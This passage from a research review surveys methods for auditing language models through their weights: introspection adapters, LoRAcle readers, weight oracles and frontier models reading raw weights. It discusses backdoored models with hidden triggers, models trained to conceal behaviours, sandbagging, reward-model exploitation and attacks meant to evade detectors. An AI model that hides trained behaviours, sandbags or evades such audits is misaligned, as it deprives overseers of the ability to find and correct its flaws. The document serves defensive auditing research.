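4. Train one further adapter, A, across all the copies. At each step, add A to some of the copies, ask "What topic were you trained on?", and adjust only A to make the correct labels more likely.
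5. Add A to a new fine-tune of the same base and ask the same question.

In symbols, training looks for the A that minimizes

−(1/n) Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | q, θ₀ + Δᵢ + A),

where q is the question and yᵢ is the label of copy i. The question never changes, so the only clue to the right label is the weight difference Δᵢ.

The method runs the changed model with A attached, rather than taking Δ as input as a metanetwork does, so an auditor has to execute the suspect model. Goel and colleagues note that A may interfere with the change it is supposed to describe, and they leave open whether A learns to interpret the weights or the activations they produce.

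In the first evaluation, the team trained each fine-tune to mention its topic only in response to a trigger. For instance, one fine-tune mentioned basketball only if the user's message began with an "SEP code" whose first three digits were correct. The team made 4,760 of these fine-tunes, trained A on 4,660 and tested it on the other 100. A language model graded the answers from 1 to 5 for similarity to the true topic.

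For Qwen3-4B, asking the question without A scored 1.21, and guessing the topic from the answers to 20 ordinary questions scored 1.38. Asking with A scored 4.76, even though the question did not include the trigger. The score fell only slightly, to 4.66 and 4.58, when the trigger was an invisible character instead of a code, even though A's training included no triggers of that kind. An adapter trained on rank-1 updates also worked on updates of higher rank. It worked well on full fine-tunes of Gemma3-4B and less well on those of Qwen3-4B.

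For the second evaluation, the team expanded a made-up news headline into 100 different stories, none of which contained the headline, and fine-tuned a model on them. The adapter had to recover the headline. It did this well too, but an adapter trained for one task was useless for the other:

| Qwen3-4B, average grade from 1 to 5 | Hidden topics | News headlines |
|---|---:|---:|
| Adapter trained on topics | 4.76 | 1.25 |
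| Adapter trained on headlines | 1.22 | 4.22 |
| No adapter | 1.21 | 1.00 |

Each adapter had learned to answer one question about one kind of fine-tune, but a real auditor does not know in advance which kind they have.

The method also failed to find triggers. When the team retrained A to report the three digits of the code, it got none of the 100 test models right for any of the five base models. A random guess would be right once in a thousand attempts, so this is no better than chance. Goel and colleagues tentatively suggest that the task may be inherently harder. A model can contain a circuit that recognises a code but can't easily be run backwards to reveal it, just as a computer can check a password against a scrambled copy without being able to unscramble it. Khilar's scan avoids this difficulty because it scores every token in the vocabulary instead of working backwards from the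 behaviour.

### More varied training examples

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, kept this design and broadened the training, preparing 682 fine-tunes, mostly of Llama 3.3 70B, in eight categories. These included backdoors, harmful role-play, simple decision rules, and odd habits that appeared in only a small share of a model's training data. To stop the adapter from relying on accidental clues, the team rewrote responses that stated a rule outright and also mixed in ordinary conversations.

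They also added a second stage of training to reduce invented answers. The adapter described fine-tunes it had not yet been trained on, a language model graded the descriptions, and they trained the adapter to prefer the accurate ones.

Using a larger base model helped more than any other change. In a comparison of Qwen3 models, the share of correct answers about new behaviours of familiar kinds rose from 37.7 percent with 0.6 billion parameters to 77.3 percent with 14 billion. Without the adapter, the share stayed below 10 percent at every size. This method of inspecting models therefore works better as the models grow, at least over this range.

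On AuditBench, the investigator agent succeeded in 59 percent of runs when it could use the introspection adapter. Shenoy and colleagues give 53 percent for the next-best tool, but Sheshadri and colleagues report 58.0 percent for text continuation, so the adapter's lead could be six points or one. Used without the agent, the adapter gave at least one correct description for 50 of the 56 models, even though the models had been trained to hide this information. An auditor would still have to pick out the correct description from the wrong ones.

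The team tried the adapter on other unfamiliar models:

- Nine models complied with harmful requests written in a cipher and behaved normally otherwise. The right description was among the five best candidates in 57.8 percent of attempts, and the method caught seven of the nine models at least once. The adapter reported that the models no longer refused harmful requests, but never mentioned the cipher.
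- One model had learned 52 related habits, all of which exploited flaws in a reward model, the system that scores answers during training. The adapter's answers revealed 16 of the habits, compared with 2 when the team questioned the model without it. None of the answers stated the common aim, which was to please the reward model.
- Two models deliberately underperformed on tests, which researchers call sandbagging. Ten earlier methods had failed to identify them reliably. With the adapter, 33.0 percent of answers claimed some form of sandbagging, but so did 15.8 percent of answers from AuditBench models that do not sandbag.

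The sandbagging result includes a false-alarm rate, which the AuditBench score does not. Because that rate is 15.8 percent, a single claim of sandbagging is weak evidence, and only a higher frequency of such claims over many answers is strong evidence.

Several hundred fine-tunes is a small training set for this method. In *WaXup*, Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé (2026) repeated the training on 520 of Shenoy and colleagues' Qwen3-14B fine-tunes and found that the adapter soon memorised them. Its score on AuditBench peaked after about 300 steps, when it had seen each fine-tune about 18 times, and then slipped.

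Their remedy is to make extra examples by averaging the weights of two fine-tunes:

θ = λθᵢ + (1 − λ)θⱼ, with λ between 0 and 1.

The average of two fine-tunes usually shows something of both behaviours because both started from the same base model. A language model merges the two descriptions into one label. Making a new example this way needs no further fine-tuning, and the best results came when three-quarters of the training examples were averages.

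Boëlle and colleagues measured the share of individual answers that named the hidden behaviour of an AuditBench model. Averaging raised this share by 4.7 percentage points, or 31 percent, implying a rise from about 15 to 20 percent. The gain was largest on transcript-trained models with KTO concealment, at 7.3 points. On document-trained models with KTO, it was only 0.36 points, from a base of about 8 percent. The team suspects that these models differ too much from the training examples for mixtures of those examples to help, and averaging cannot produce a behaviour that neither of the two fine-tunes has.

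### Reading an update with a separate model

An auditor who does not want to run a suspect model needs a tool that takes the model's weights as input. De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) built one in *LoRAcles* by training a language model to accept a LoRA adapter as part of its prompt and answer questions about the adapter.

*LoRAcle*, the Hugging Face page for one version, explains how the weights get into the prompt. The program decomposes the change in each weight matrix the same way Han and colleagues do and keeps the 16 strongest directions. It keeps the input directions for matrices that take in the running vector, which passes from layer to layer, and the output directions for matrices that add to it. Each direction kept has as many entries as the running vector, so it fits into the reader where a token would.

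This version uses Qwen3-Coder-30B, which has 48 layers with seven kinds of matrix in each, so an update becomes 16 × 48 × 7 = 5,376 vectors of 2,048 numbers. The reader's prompt contains the same number of placeholders. After an early layer, the program adds one direction v to the running vector h at each placeholder:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ v/‖v‖.

The bars stand for length, so every direction has the same length as the vector it is added to. This keeps the input in a range the reader can handle, but it discards the directions' strengths and keeps only their order. The reader also gets only one side of each change. For a query matrix, it gets the inputs the matrix has become sensitive to, but not the matrix's response to them.

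In Qwen3-Coder-30B, a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains 128 alternative MLPs, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. Averaging the experts' changes before the decomposition weakened the signal about a hundredfold, because the changes partly cancelled. The program therefore finds the strongest directions across all the experts together. An auditor would also need to avoid this averaging with any other mixture-of-experts model.

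The method can scale because of how its training data is made. The team trains an adapter on a few documents of the kind used for pretraining, then trains the reader to answer questions about those documents given only the adapter. For an adapter trained on articles about asthma, for instance, the reader might have to say what the articles recommended. The answers come from the documents, so nobody has to implant a behaviour and write a description of it. In the Qwen3-Coder version, each adapter took only 16 training steps. The scarcity of independently trained large models is not an obstacle either, because all the adapters start from one base model. However, a reader works for only that base model, since the directions have no meaning in another.

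De Schamphelaere and colleagues trained readers for Qwen3-14B and Llama 3.3 70B on up to 100,000 adapters. They report that performance improved smoothly over that range, though the method may need changes to scale further. They also claim that the readers get the best results of any tool on AuditBench, can sometimes name triggers that consist of a subject or situation, and can detect subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from data that seems unrelated to that trait.

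A developer who posts as ceselder reports in *Dynamic-rank LoRAcle (v2, rslora)*, one of the project's Hugging Face pages, that a Qwen3-14B reader produced at least one correct description in six for 48.2 percent of the AuditBench models. Only 13.1 percent of the individual answers were correct. The developer chose this checkpoint because it did best on AuditBench, so both figures are probably somewhat too high. Using looser descriptions of the hidden behaviours in the answer key raised scores by a factor of 1.3 to 2.5.

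A further test varied how many directions the reader received from each matrix. The reader named the behaviour of 8.9 percent of the models when given only the strongest direction, 28.6 percent when given 8, and 35.7 percent when given 32. Much of what it needs therefore lies outside the strongest direction, the one that several backdoor detectors examine. The headline score of 48.2 percent also came from a reader given up to 32 directions, so the gap between that score and 35.7 percent is a reason not to treat either as precise.

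Another of the project's pages, *loracle-ablation-N2500-loras*, compares readers trained on different numbers of adapters:

| Training adapters | AuditBench models described correctly at least once | Individual answers correct |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 2,500 | 14.3% | 4.8% |
| 5,000 | 25.0% | 8.3% |
| 7,500 | 19.6% | 7.1% |
| 10,000 | 23.2% | 8.9% |
| 25,000 | 30.4% | 9.8% |

Training the reader on more adapters improved results overall, despite a dip at 7,500 adapters. But the reader trained on the most adapters also trained for five times as many steps as the one trained on the fewest, which may explain some of the improvement. In a small test of trigger recovery on 20 fine-tunes, the share of correct answers fell with more adapters, from 15.0 to 6.2 percent.

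It is hard to tell from these figures whether reading weights works better than questioning the changed model. Boëlle and colleagues' adapter got about 20 percent of individual answers right on the same Qwen3-14B models, compared with 13.1 percent for ceselder's reader, but the two used different questions and graders. The 59 percent for introspection adapters comes from a different base model and an agent that could follow up on what it found. The separate reader has a clear safety advantage because it doesn't require running the suspect model.

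### Checking that the answers come from the weights

A fluent description is weak evidence that the reader used the weights, since a language model can write a plausible account of a fine-tune without them. The *LoRAcle* page reports a control for this. For each of 181 fine-tunes absent from training, the developers measured the reader's loss on the correct answer when it was given that fine-tune's directions, random noise, or a different fine-tune's directions. A lower loss means a better prediction.

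| What the reader received | Loss per token |
|---|---:|
| The fine-tune's own directions | 1.80 |
| Random noise | 2.49 |
| Another fine-tune's directions | 2.68 |

The loss is an average negative logarithm, so a gap of 0.69 means the right weights roughly double the probability of each correct token compared with noise. Another fine-tune's weights were worse than noise because they led the reader to the wrong subject. These results are good evidence that the reader uses the weights, but weaker evidence about hidden behaviours, because the fine-tunes covered many subjects and identifying the subject alone would create a large gap. According to the page, the reader tends to get the subject right but may attach a fact to the wrong name.

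The same check showed that an earlier reader had never learned to use the weights, because its predictions were no better with the right adapter than with the wrong one. This first version, described on the ceselder page, scored 0 percent on AuditBench. It was trained on adapters of rank 1 to 32, stored with a scaling rule that made the size of the directions vary 32-fold. A different scaling rule fixed the problem.

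In *Imprint Reader*, Chen, Lin and Shao (2026) built such controls into the training. Their Reader is a copy of Qwen3-14B. In each training step, they add an update to its weights, ask it a neutral question about what has changed, and adjust the Reader but not the update. In a quarter of the examples, the update is empty or random noise, and the correct response is that it contains nothing readable.

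Chen and colleagues' method is similar to Goel and colleagues'. In both, the model that answers has weights θ₀ + Δ + R, where R is the change the reader learned. Goel and colleagues restrict R to a small adapter, while Chen and colleagues let it change every weight. Both methods run the model with the update Δ applied, rather than giving Δ to a model as input data.

The team used 8,592 facts and 8,592 behaviours. They kept a fact only if the base model could not answer questions about it before the update and could afterwards, so that the Reader's failures would not simply reflect updates that had failed to teach the fact. On new updates, the Reader got at least one of 100 attempts right for 16 percent of behaviours and 2 percent of facts. Giving it the correct update instead of another of the same kind lowered the loss by 0.1255 per token, which makes each correct token about 13 percent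 more probable. The Reader therefore does use the update, but far too weakly for auditing.

These figures look much worse than the LoRAcle results, but part of the difference is that recovering one exact fact is harder than recognising a subject, and swapping between updates of the same kind is a stricter control than swapping between unrelated subjects. The Reader did better when the team supplied a description and used the Reader's gradients to find the weights connected with it. Removing the half percent of weight rows that these gradients linked to maintaining safety boundaries raised the original model's refusal rate on harmful prompts from 57.9 to 64.1 percent. Gradients from the untrained model did not produce the intended shifts. A reader of this kind might therefore be more useful for testing an existing suspicion about a fine-tune than for discovering what it taught the model.

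### Methods without a trained reader

Training a reader takes thousands of fine-tunes, but an auditor can also study weight differences without one. *SVD on Weight Differences for Model Auditing* applies singular value truncation to the AuditBench models, keeping only the strongest terms of each weight difference. This works well on models trained on documents but poorly on those trained on transcripts.

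Text continuation has the same strength and weakness, although it never looks at the weights. Training on 40,000 documents about one behaviour probably leaves a trace that many tools can detect. A tool tested only on models trained this way would look far more capable than it is. AuditBench also gives truncation a particular opportunity, because each weight difference is the sum of one adapter for the behaviour and another for its concealment. If the concealment is mostly in the weaker terms, truncation removes it. If an attacker trained both together, the concealment might not be separable in this way.

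Weight arithmetic suits an auditor who already knows which trait to look for. Researchers make two small fine-tunes, one that shows the trait and one that shows its opposite, and subtract one weight difference from the other:

d = Δ₊ − Δ₋.

For flattery, one fine-tune would learn to praise weak essays and the other to criticise them. Whatever the two share, such as the subject and the answer format, mostly cancels, leaving d as an estimate of the direction for flattery. Adding d to a model's weights strengthens the trait, and subtracting d weakens it. In early experiments, this often carried over to new situations better than adding a similar direction to the model's activations.

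A developer could also check periodically during training how far the weights have moved along d. That might reveal a growing trait before anyone has found a prompt that brings it out. The evidence for this use is still preliminary. The developer also needs a separate direction for each trait, so this check would not detect a trait that nobody thought of.

### From narrow fine-tunes to broad post-training

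Nearly all the successes so far involve fine-tunes that taught the model one main thing. Post-training, which turns a pretrained text predictor into an assistant, teaches a frontier model many things over several stages. De Schamphelaere and colleagues acknowledge that LoRAcles sometimes invent answers and report only the most salient changes, which limits their use beyond narrow fine-tunes. In a frontier model, the most salient changes would presumably be that it follows instructions, holds conversations and writes code. A mild tendency to favour its developer's products might be much less salient.

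The test on the model with 52 reward-exploiting habits is the closest of these to broad training, and its result is not encouraging. The introspection adapter revealed fewer than a third of the habits and missed the aim that explained them. That aim would have been more useful to an auditor than any single habit, because it predicts what the model will do in new situations.

The updates also differ in how many directions they can have. A rank-16 adapter has at most 16 per matrix, so the LoRAcle reader can take in all of them. A full update to a 2,048-by-2,048 matrix can have 2,048. To read a full fine-tune, the program keeps the strongest 16 and drops the rest, which may be one reason LoRAcles can describe only some of the behaviours that full fine-tunes learn. Researchers could measure how fast accuracy falls as a change spreads over more directions, by teaching the same behaviour in narrower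 and broader training runs.

Developers also rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out responses and training reinforces the ones that score well. The labelled fine-tunes in these experiments learned mostly by imitating examples, and Boëlle and colleagues consider extending their method to reinforcement learning an open problem. Sheshadri and colleagues similarly say that AuditBench's behaviours were trained explicitly and narrowly, and that behaviours that emerge from broad training may be harder to find.

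The choice of reference checkpoint also matters, because a behaviour may already be present in the base model. Shenoy and colleagues tested this case, though with only two behaviours. An AuditBench behaviour appeared in 22 to 26 percent of answers when they added it after training the adapter, and still appeared in 8 to 10 percent when it was in the base model all along. The adapter runs the whole model, including whatever the base already contained, whereas a LoRAcle receives only the weight difference, which does not include older behaviours.

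An auditor can avoid that loss by choosing an earlier reference, such as the model before any post-training, but the weight difference will then include everything the developer has taught the model since. A later reference gives a narrower difference that is easier to read but more likely to leave out the flaw. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) studies behaviours beyond those deliberately planted, but it still uses a known base model and a weight difference, so the auditor still has to choose a reference.

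## Reading small transformers with no reference copy

An auditor who reads a model's full weights does not need a reference checkpoint, and a flaw already in the base model does not cancel out. In *Weight Oracles*, Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained a language model to read whole transformers this way and used it to look for backdoors. The transformers are tiny, and the team considers scaling to realistic sizes the main open challenge.

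### Turning matrix rows into tokens

The reader, which the team calls an oracle, is Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a language model with about 3 billion parameters. Each target is a one-layer transformer with a width of 8, two attention heads and 16 MLP neurons. It takes four tokens from a vocabulary of 1,000 and picks one of ten classes. The team trains every target on a different random assignment of tokens to classes.

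Like the readers in *LoRAcles*, the oracle takes in weights as vectors placed where words would normally go. Kabra and colleagues cut every matrix of the target into rows, and a row w from matrix m becomes

x = Pw + eₘ,

where P is a learned matrix that expands the row's 8 or 16 numbers to the reader's width of 2,048, and eₘ is a learned label for the matrix. These vectors go into the prompt alongside a question in English.

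The four attention matrices have 8 rows each, the two MLP matrices have 16 and 8, and the classifier has 10. A target therefore takes up 66 tokens, one per row, plus a few for its biases and normalisation weights. Kabra and colleagues report about 2,000 parameters per target, excluding the embedding table, but the layer sizes they list add up to only 600 or 700.

The team leaves the embedding table out of the prompt. The table's 8,000 numbers distinguish one token from another, so without them the reader could not identify a trigger even if it detected the backdoor.

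### From 45 percent to 99 percent

The team first tested whether a language model can calculate with weights presented this way. The reader had to predict a target's output from the target's weights and an input. Most of that calculation is dot products between a matrix row and a vector. For example, the row (2, −1) and the vector (3, 4) give 2×3 + (−1)×4 = 2.

The reader first trained on random ten-row matrices, where it had to identify which row had the largest dot product with a given vector. Its accuracy stayed near 10 percent, the same as guessing, for about 2,000 steps, then jumped to about 92 percent around step 2,200. Accuracy never jumped when the team removed the labels eₘ, because the reader then could not tell the weights from the vector. It also never jumped at a third of the learning rate, so learning this task is sensitive to the training settings.

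The reader then had to work through a whole MLP block at once:

h + W₂ GELU(W₁h),

where GELU is a smooth version of the function that turns negative numbers into zero. Accuracy stopped at 45 percent. The block only adds a correction to h, so its output often resembles its input, and a classifier that saw h but none of the MLP weights scored 45.1 percent. The reader had found the same shortcut and gained nothing from W₁ and W₂.

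Kabra and colleagues solved this by splitting up the calculation. For each pass through the target, the reader runs five times, each time multiplying one weight matrix by a vector. Ordinary code handles everything in between, including normalisation, GELU, biases and one of the attention matrices. After training on random matrices, the reader was right 88 to 93 percent of the time when it started on real transformers, and by the end it reached 99.0 percent on transformers it had not trained on.

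The 99 percent result is good evidence that a language model can learn to multiply a small matrix by a vector, whatever the matrix contains. The code chained the steps, so the result is not evidence that the model can chain them itself. The 45 percent result shows that this reader learned a shortcut under this training, but chaining in a single pass may still be possible.

A larger model without special training had similar trouble but could overcome it by writing out its reasoning. In *When Can a Rewiring Control Test LLM Weight Readers?*, Kumar and Najan (2026) gave Qwen3.8-27B the weights of networks with 67 parameters. When it had to answer immediately, it was right 29.7 percent of the time with the weights and 29.2 percent without them. In another test, they let the model reason at length and rewired each network to change its function while keeping the usual statistics of every layer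 the same. The model's answers matched the new function on 90.6 percent of the affected inputs. Written reasoning can apparently replace the external code, at least for very small networks.

Even perfect simulation would not find a backdoor on its own, because it gives no more information than running the target on the same input. Kabra and colleagues therefore went on to ask questions about the target as a whole.

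### Training on harmless defects

Earlier detectors that read full weights usually learned from backdoored examples. Langosco et al. (2023), in *Detecting Backdoors with Meta-Models*, trained one on about 4,000 clean and backdoored image networks. It was over 99 percent accurate on familiar kinds of trigger but had only some success on others. Kabra and colleagues used no backdoored models in training. Their oracle learned from about 4,400 small transformers that were either clean or had a defect the team considered harmless:

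| Defect | How the team makes it |
|---|---|
| Amplified attention | Multiplies the value and output matrices by 1.1 to 1.8 |
| Rank-1 injection | Adds one strong direction to the same two matrices |
| Subtle variants | Makes weaker changes of both kinds |
| Dominant token | Trains the model to give one class whenever a certain token appears |
| Soft trigger | Favours a class depending on position |
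| Dead neurons | Sets 2 to 8 of the 16 MLP neurons to zero |
| Noisy weights | Adds random noise |
| Random weights | Skips training |
| Classifier anomaly | Amplifies some rows of the classifier |

The paper counts ten of these "pathologies", but one of the ten is the clean model.

The oracle learned to answer 17 fixed questions, such as whether the model has dead neurons or how large its value and output matrices are. A few lines of code could answer many of them exactly. To test a model, the team asks the oracle 13 of these questions, converts each answer into a number that is positive if the answer is suspicious, and combines the numbers into one score. A typical clean model scored −55.5, and an easily detected backdoored model scored +93.5.

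The backdoors in the test resembled the training defects more than this set-up suggests. In a model with the dominant-token defect, one token forces one class, which is almost what the tested backdoors do. Kabra and colleagues acknowledge that this defect is the closest to a backdoor, but argue that it lacks a backdoor's targeted behaviour. About a third of the training models also had changes to the value and output matrices, the same two that the standard attack relies on. The experiment therefore shows that a detector can work without training on backdoored examples if its designers can guess what marks a backdoor will leave. Retraining without the dominant-token defect would show how much the detector's performance depended on it.

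The oracle also has a kind of reference, because all the clean targets share one architecture and one sort of task. Their value matrices have a norm of about 1.6, which provides a baseline for judging whether a norm is large. A frontier model has no such population of clean models to define what is normal for it.

### Results on four attacks

In the standard attack, the trigger is the first of the four tokens, so the attention layer must carry information about it to the last position, where the target model makes its prediction. The test set contained 50 clean and 50 backdoored models with random triggers and target classes. The oracle's AUROC was 0.93 ± 0.04 over five runs. At one threshold, it caught 94 percent of the backdoored models and wrongly flagged 20 percent of the clean ones, a false-alarm rate the team considers too high for deployment.

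The AUROC fell to 0.81 in a harder test that mixed four attacks in equal proportions. The table compares the oracle with two hand-made statistics: the overall size of the weights, and a combined measure of how strong and how concentrated the value and output matrices are.

| Attack | What the attacker does | Overall size | Value and output measure | Oracle |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Standard | Puts the trigger first | 0.410 | 0.927 | 0.889 |
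| Penalised | Also trains the model to look normal on the hand-made statistics | 0.396 | 0.802 | 0.822 |
| Last position | Puts the trigger last, so it largely bypasses attention | 0.475 | 0.516 | 0.744 |
| Stealth | Gives the backdoor a fiftieth of its usual weight in training | 0.595 | 0.445 | 0.774 |

The measure based on the value and output matrices works well when the backdoor runs through them and leaves a strong mark. It performs close to chance when the trigger comes last or the mark is faint. Detectors of poisoned LoRA adapters similarly do worse on unseen attacks. The oracle scores between 0.74 and 0.89 in every case, so it is more useful to an auditor who doesn't know what attack to expect.

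On the standard attack, though, the hand-made measure did better than the oracle. Elsewhere, the paper compares 0.752 for the strongest measure of this type with the oracle's 0.93, so it is unclear whether the oracle has any advantage on the standard attack. If the mixture also contained 50 backdoored models, each attack had only about a dozen, and an AUROC near 0.8 would have a standard error of about 0.08. The oracle's leads on the last-position and stealth attacks are probably real, but its lead on the penalised attack could easily be due to chance.

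The oracle's scores in the table use what the paper calls a gap-weighted average of the answers. If the weights are based on gaps between clean and backdoored models, the method needed labelled backdoored models to set them after all.

None of the attackers tried to evade the oracle itself. The penalised attack targeted the hand-made statistics, and it wasn't very effective even against those, since the value and output measure still reached 0.802. An attacker with a copy of the oracle could add its suspicion score to the training penalty. The test also covered only single-token triggers that force a single class.

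Kabra and colleagues conclude that the oracle detects statistical correlates of backdoors, not the mechanism. Khilar describes the trace that the trigger scan picks up in the same way. Kabra and colleagues suspect that the oracle learned a rule specific to the attention pathway, because it did worst when the trigger came last. One backdoored model whose weights had barely changed scored −56.5, which made it look slightly cleaner than the typical clean model.

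Most of the useful information is already present in the reader's early layers. A linear classifier reached an AUROC of 0.88 using activations from the reader's first 11 layers, compared with 0.93 using those from the final two. A much smaller detector trained on the same defects might therefore do as well as the reader, but the team did not test one.

Learning to simulate transformers did not help much with finding backdoors either. Starting the oracle with the row projections and labels from the simulation phase raised its AUROC on the standard attack from 0.889 to 0.974, but lowered it from 0.744 to 0.566 on the last-position attack and from 0.774 to 0.496 on the stealth attack. The team still thinks simulation will be needed for the best-hidden backdoors, which are built with cryptography so that no practical search can trigger them.

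### How many tokens a large model would fill

At one token per row, a 70-billion-parameter model whose rows are 8,192 numbers wide would fill about

70,000,000,000 / 8,192 ≈ 8.5 million tokens.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists the matrix sizes for Meta's 70-billion-parameter model, so this can be checked one matrix at a time. The last MLP matrix has rows of 28,672 numbers and columns of 8,192, so the count below divides it into columns.

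| Part of the model | Tokens |
|---|---:|
| Query and output matrices | 16,384 |
| Key and value matrices | 2,048 |
| Three MLP matrices | 86,016 |
| One layer | 104,448 |
| All 80 layers | 8,355,840 |

The embedding table and the final output layer account for most of the difference from 8.5 million.

Qwen gives the reader's context length as 32,768 tokens, so the weights would fill it about 260 times. Even the million-token context described in Anthropic's *1M context is now generally available for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6* would hold less than an eighth of them. A model could not read a copy of itself either. *Quick thoughts on meta-models for interpreting model weights*, by iter.ca, calculates that the context of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 can hold 6.71 percent of its own weights.

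Smaller models also reach the context limit. A standard transformer layer of width d has about 12d² weights, so at d weights per token, L layers fill about 12Ld tokens. A model with six layers of width 455 would fill the reader's context with only 15 million parameters. This roughly agrees with Kabra and colleagues' own estimate that the method becomes impractical beyond a few million parameters.

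A 3-billion-parameter reader would also be too narrow. It can expand a row of 8 numbers to 2,048 without loss, but compressing a row of 8,192 numbers to 2,048 must discard three-quarters of the directions in which rows can differ. Splitting each row into four tokens would avoid the loss but raise the total to 34 million tokens. Reading one layer at a time would reduce the prompt to a manageable length of about 104,000 tokens, but a backdoor spread across layers might look normal in each one.

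### Whether compression would keep the evidence

Kabra and colleagues suggest shrinking the input with low-rank decompositions or sparse autoencoders, but they have not tested whether the signs of a backdoor would remain.

A low-rank decomposition needs one input direction and one output direction for each term it keeps. Llama's 80 layers have seven matrices each, or 560 in total. If each direction takes one token, 32,768 tokens allow 29 terms per matrix, while the larger matrices have 8,192 terms. The readers in *LoRAcles* can work with so few directions because a LoRA adapter contains only a few.

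Full weight matrices are much harder to reduce. *SMoA* (2026) cites work by Staats and colleagues showing that the matrices of pretrained transformers are close to full rank, and that removing their weakest terms can make a model worse, especially after fine-tuning or alignment training. In the small transformers that *Global Low-Rank, Local Full-Rank* (2026) examines, keeping 50 terms per matrix preserved about 88 percent of the energy (the sum of the squared singular values) but left performance at chance. *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (2026) reports that removing the weakest directions from a language model's output matrix can do more harm than removing random ones. In *Spectral Weight Decay* (2026), even a 257-million-parameter model trained to have more compressible matrices lost quality sharply below a certain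 rank.

An auditor needs the compressed model to keep the signs of a backdoor, but doesn't need it to work. In these small transformers, the standard attack creates a dominant direction in the value matrix, which compression would probably preserve. Compression might remove a faint backdoor, and an attacker who knew the cut-off could try to keep the backdoor below it. The strongest directions in a large model's full weights would mostly reflect ordinary language ability, because there is no reference checkpoint to subtract.

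A sparse autoencoder describes each vector as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. On its own, this shortens the description of each row but doesn't reduce the number of rows. An autoencoder trained on ordinary weights might also reproduce unusual rows poorly and so remove the anomaly the auditor is looking for.

Researchers could test both ideas on transformers of a few million parameters, which fit in the reader's context without compression. They would train one oracle on the full rows and another on the compressed rows, then compare their AUROC on each attack, especially the stealth one.

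## Giving raw weight files to general-purpose language models

Kabra and colleagues had to train their reader before it could use weights at all. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (November 2026), Takehi, Teoh and colleagues claimed that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's general-purpose language model, can read and write the weights of small networks with no special training. They call this weight-space programming. Other researchers began testing the claim within days, and their results suggest that running calculations matters more than seeing the weights, at least for the small networks they used.

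### Which results came from raw weights

The original post describes eight experiments that gave Astra different tools. *Weight-Space Programming* (Maier, 2026) reviews all eight. In the table, a forward pass is one run of the network on some input.

| Task | What Astra could use | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Name the game a network plays | Raw weights only | 4 of 4 |
| Name the shape an image generator draws | Raw weights only | 3 of 3 |
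| Repair a network that drives a simulated car | Raw weights only | Successes rose from 0 of 256 to 1,024 of 1,024 |
| Write networks for three simple games | The games' rules and code, no tools | Beat the team's longest-trained network in one game |
| Name the language that small text models learned | Weights and Python | 6 of 6 |
| Write a network that plays Go | Python and up to 50 forward passes | Won 81 to 84 percent of games against two small trained networks |
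| Pick the flattering model out of two | Weights and Python, then also attention patterns | 0 of 4, then 3 of 3 |
| Improve a language model's mathematics | Weights, Python and up to 50 forward passes | Score rose from 7.9 to 48.1 percent |

The mathematics result attracted the most attention, but it is weak evidence about reading raw weights. Astra used code and trial runs to find that Qwen3.5-0.8B often got stuck repeating itself, and removed one direction from 131,072 weights in two layers. The share of answers that hit the length limit fell from 93 to 33 percent. The edit therefore let the model finish its answers but did not make it better at mathematics.

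Of the eight tests, the flattery test is the closest to a real audit, and Astra failed it when it had only the weights. It succeeded three times with attention patterns, but guessing would produce that result one time in eight.

Writing a network is also easier to explain than reading a trained one, because Astra plans a set of rules and then turns them into weights. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) found that only 815 of the 20,486 weights in Astra's network for the game Breakout were nonzero. Two language models translated this network back into Python programs that chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 positions tested. This is little evidence that a language model could translate a network trained on the same game, because a trained network uses nearly all its weights.

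It is also unclear whether the ability arose without relevant training. In Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another's brains*, Oxford researcher Fazl Barez says Astra probably learned from earlier experiments in which people did the same thing. Goworek and colleagues suspect the ability came from later stages of training, because it improved between model versions that split text into tokens the same way.

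### Reading the layout of a game

Goworek and colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute repeated the game test three times for each of the four networks. Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 each named the right game in all 12 attempts. Both did no better than chance when the team shuffled the weights within each matrix, so they were not just guessing from the prompt. Qwen3.8-27B, a much smaller model with public weights, was right in 50 of 132 attempts, compared with 17 of 116 when the networks' weights were shuffled.

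Most of the useful information was in the first layer. Each network takes a 10-by-10 board as input, and the prompt identifies which inputs represent the player, moving objects, rewards and obstacles. Each first-layer weight therefore corresponds to a known square and kind of object. Weights for squares where an object never appeared keep their small starting values, so the large weights form a map of where each kind of object appeared. In Breakout, the player's map shows the paddle as a line along the bottom row. A few lines of code can draw these maps, and a person can recognise the game from them.

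To test whether Astra could recover more than the map, the team trained networks on three games absent from the original post. In a version of Whac-A-Mole, Astra found the nine holes and named the game in all three runs. But it wrongly inferred that the player collects moles by stepping on them, when the player hits them with the "do nothing" action. In another game, the player is an asteroid dodging shots from a spaceship, and Astra never detected that the ship was firing. It did better once in a shooting game, where it inferred that "up" and "down" must do something other than move the player, who never leaves one row. Astra generally recovered where things were but not what the actions did, which an auditor would usually need to know.

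### Filling the gaps with familiar datasets

Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, tested whether such answers come from recognising a familiar template. He trained image classifiers of about 125,000 parameters on five datasets and gave their weights to Opus 5.5 as text, rounded to three decimal places. The prompts included the formula for each layer but no dataset or class names, and Opus had no tools. One prompt asked which dataset the network had learned. A later prompt asked what the images showed and what each output meant, and avoided wording that might suggest a famous dataset.

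| What the network had learned | Opus 5.5's answer | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---:|
| CIFAR-10, photos of animals and vehicles | CIFAR-10 | 90 to 92% |
| Japanese characters | Handwritten digits | 80 to 85% |
| Fast food | CIFAR-10 | 45 to 60% |
| Satellite images (second prompt) | Animal photos from CIFAR-10 | 70% |

The satellite network was 99.57 percent accurate, so poor training does not explain the last error. Opus 5.5 found a feature that seemed to respond to dark green and favoured one output, and it called that output "frog" when it stood for trees.

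Opus 5.5 was much better at small calculations. It worked out that one network had stopped training after about three updates by recognising the number 0.729 in the weights. Some of the stored averages in these networks start at 1 and keep 90 percent of their old value at each update, so about 0.9³ = 0.729 of the starting value remains after three.

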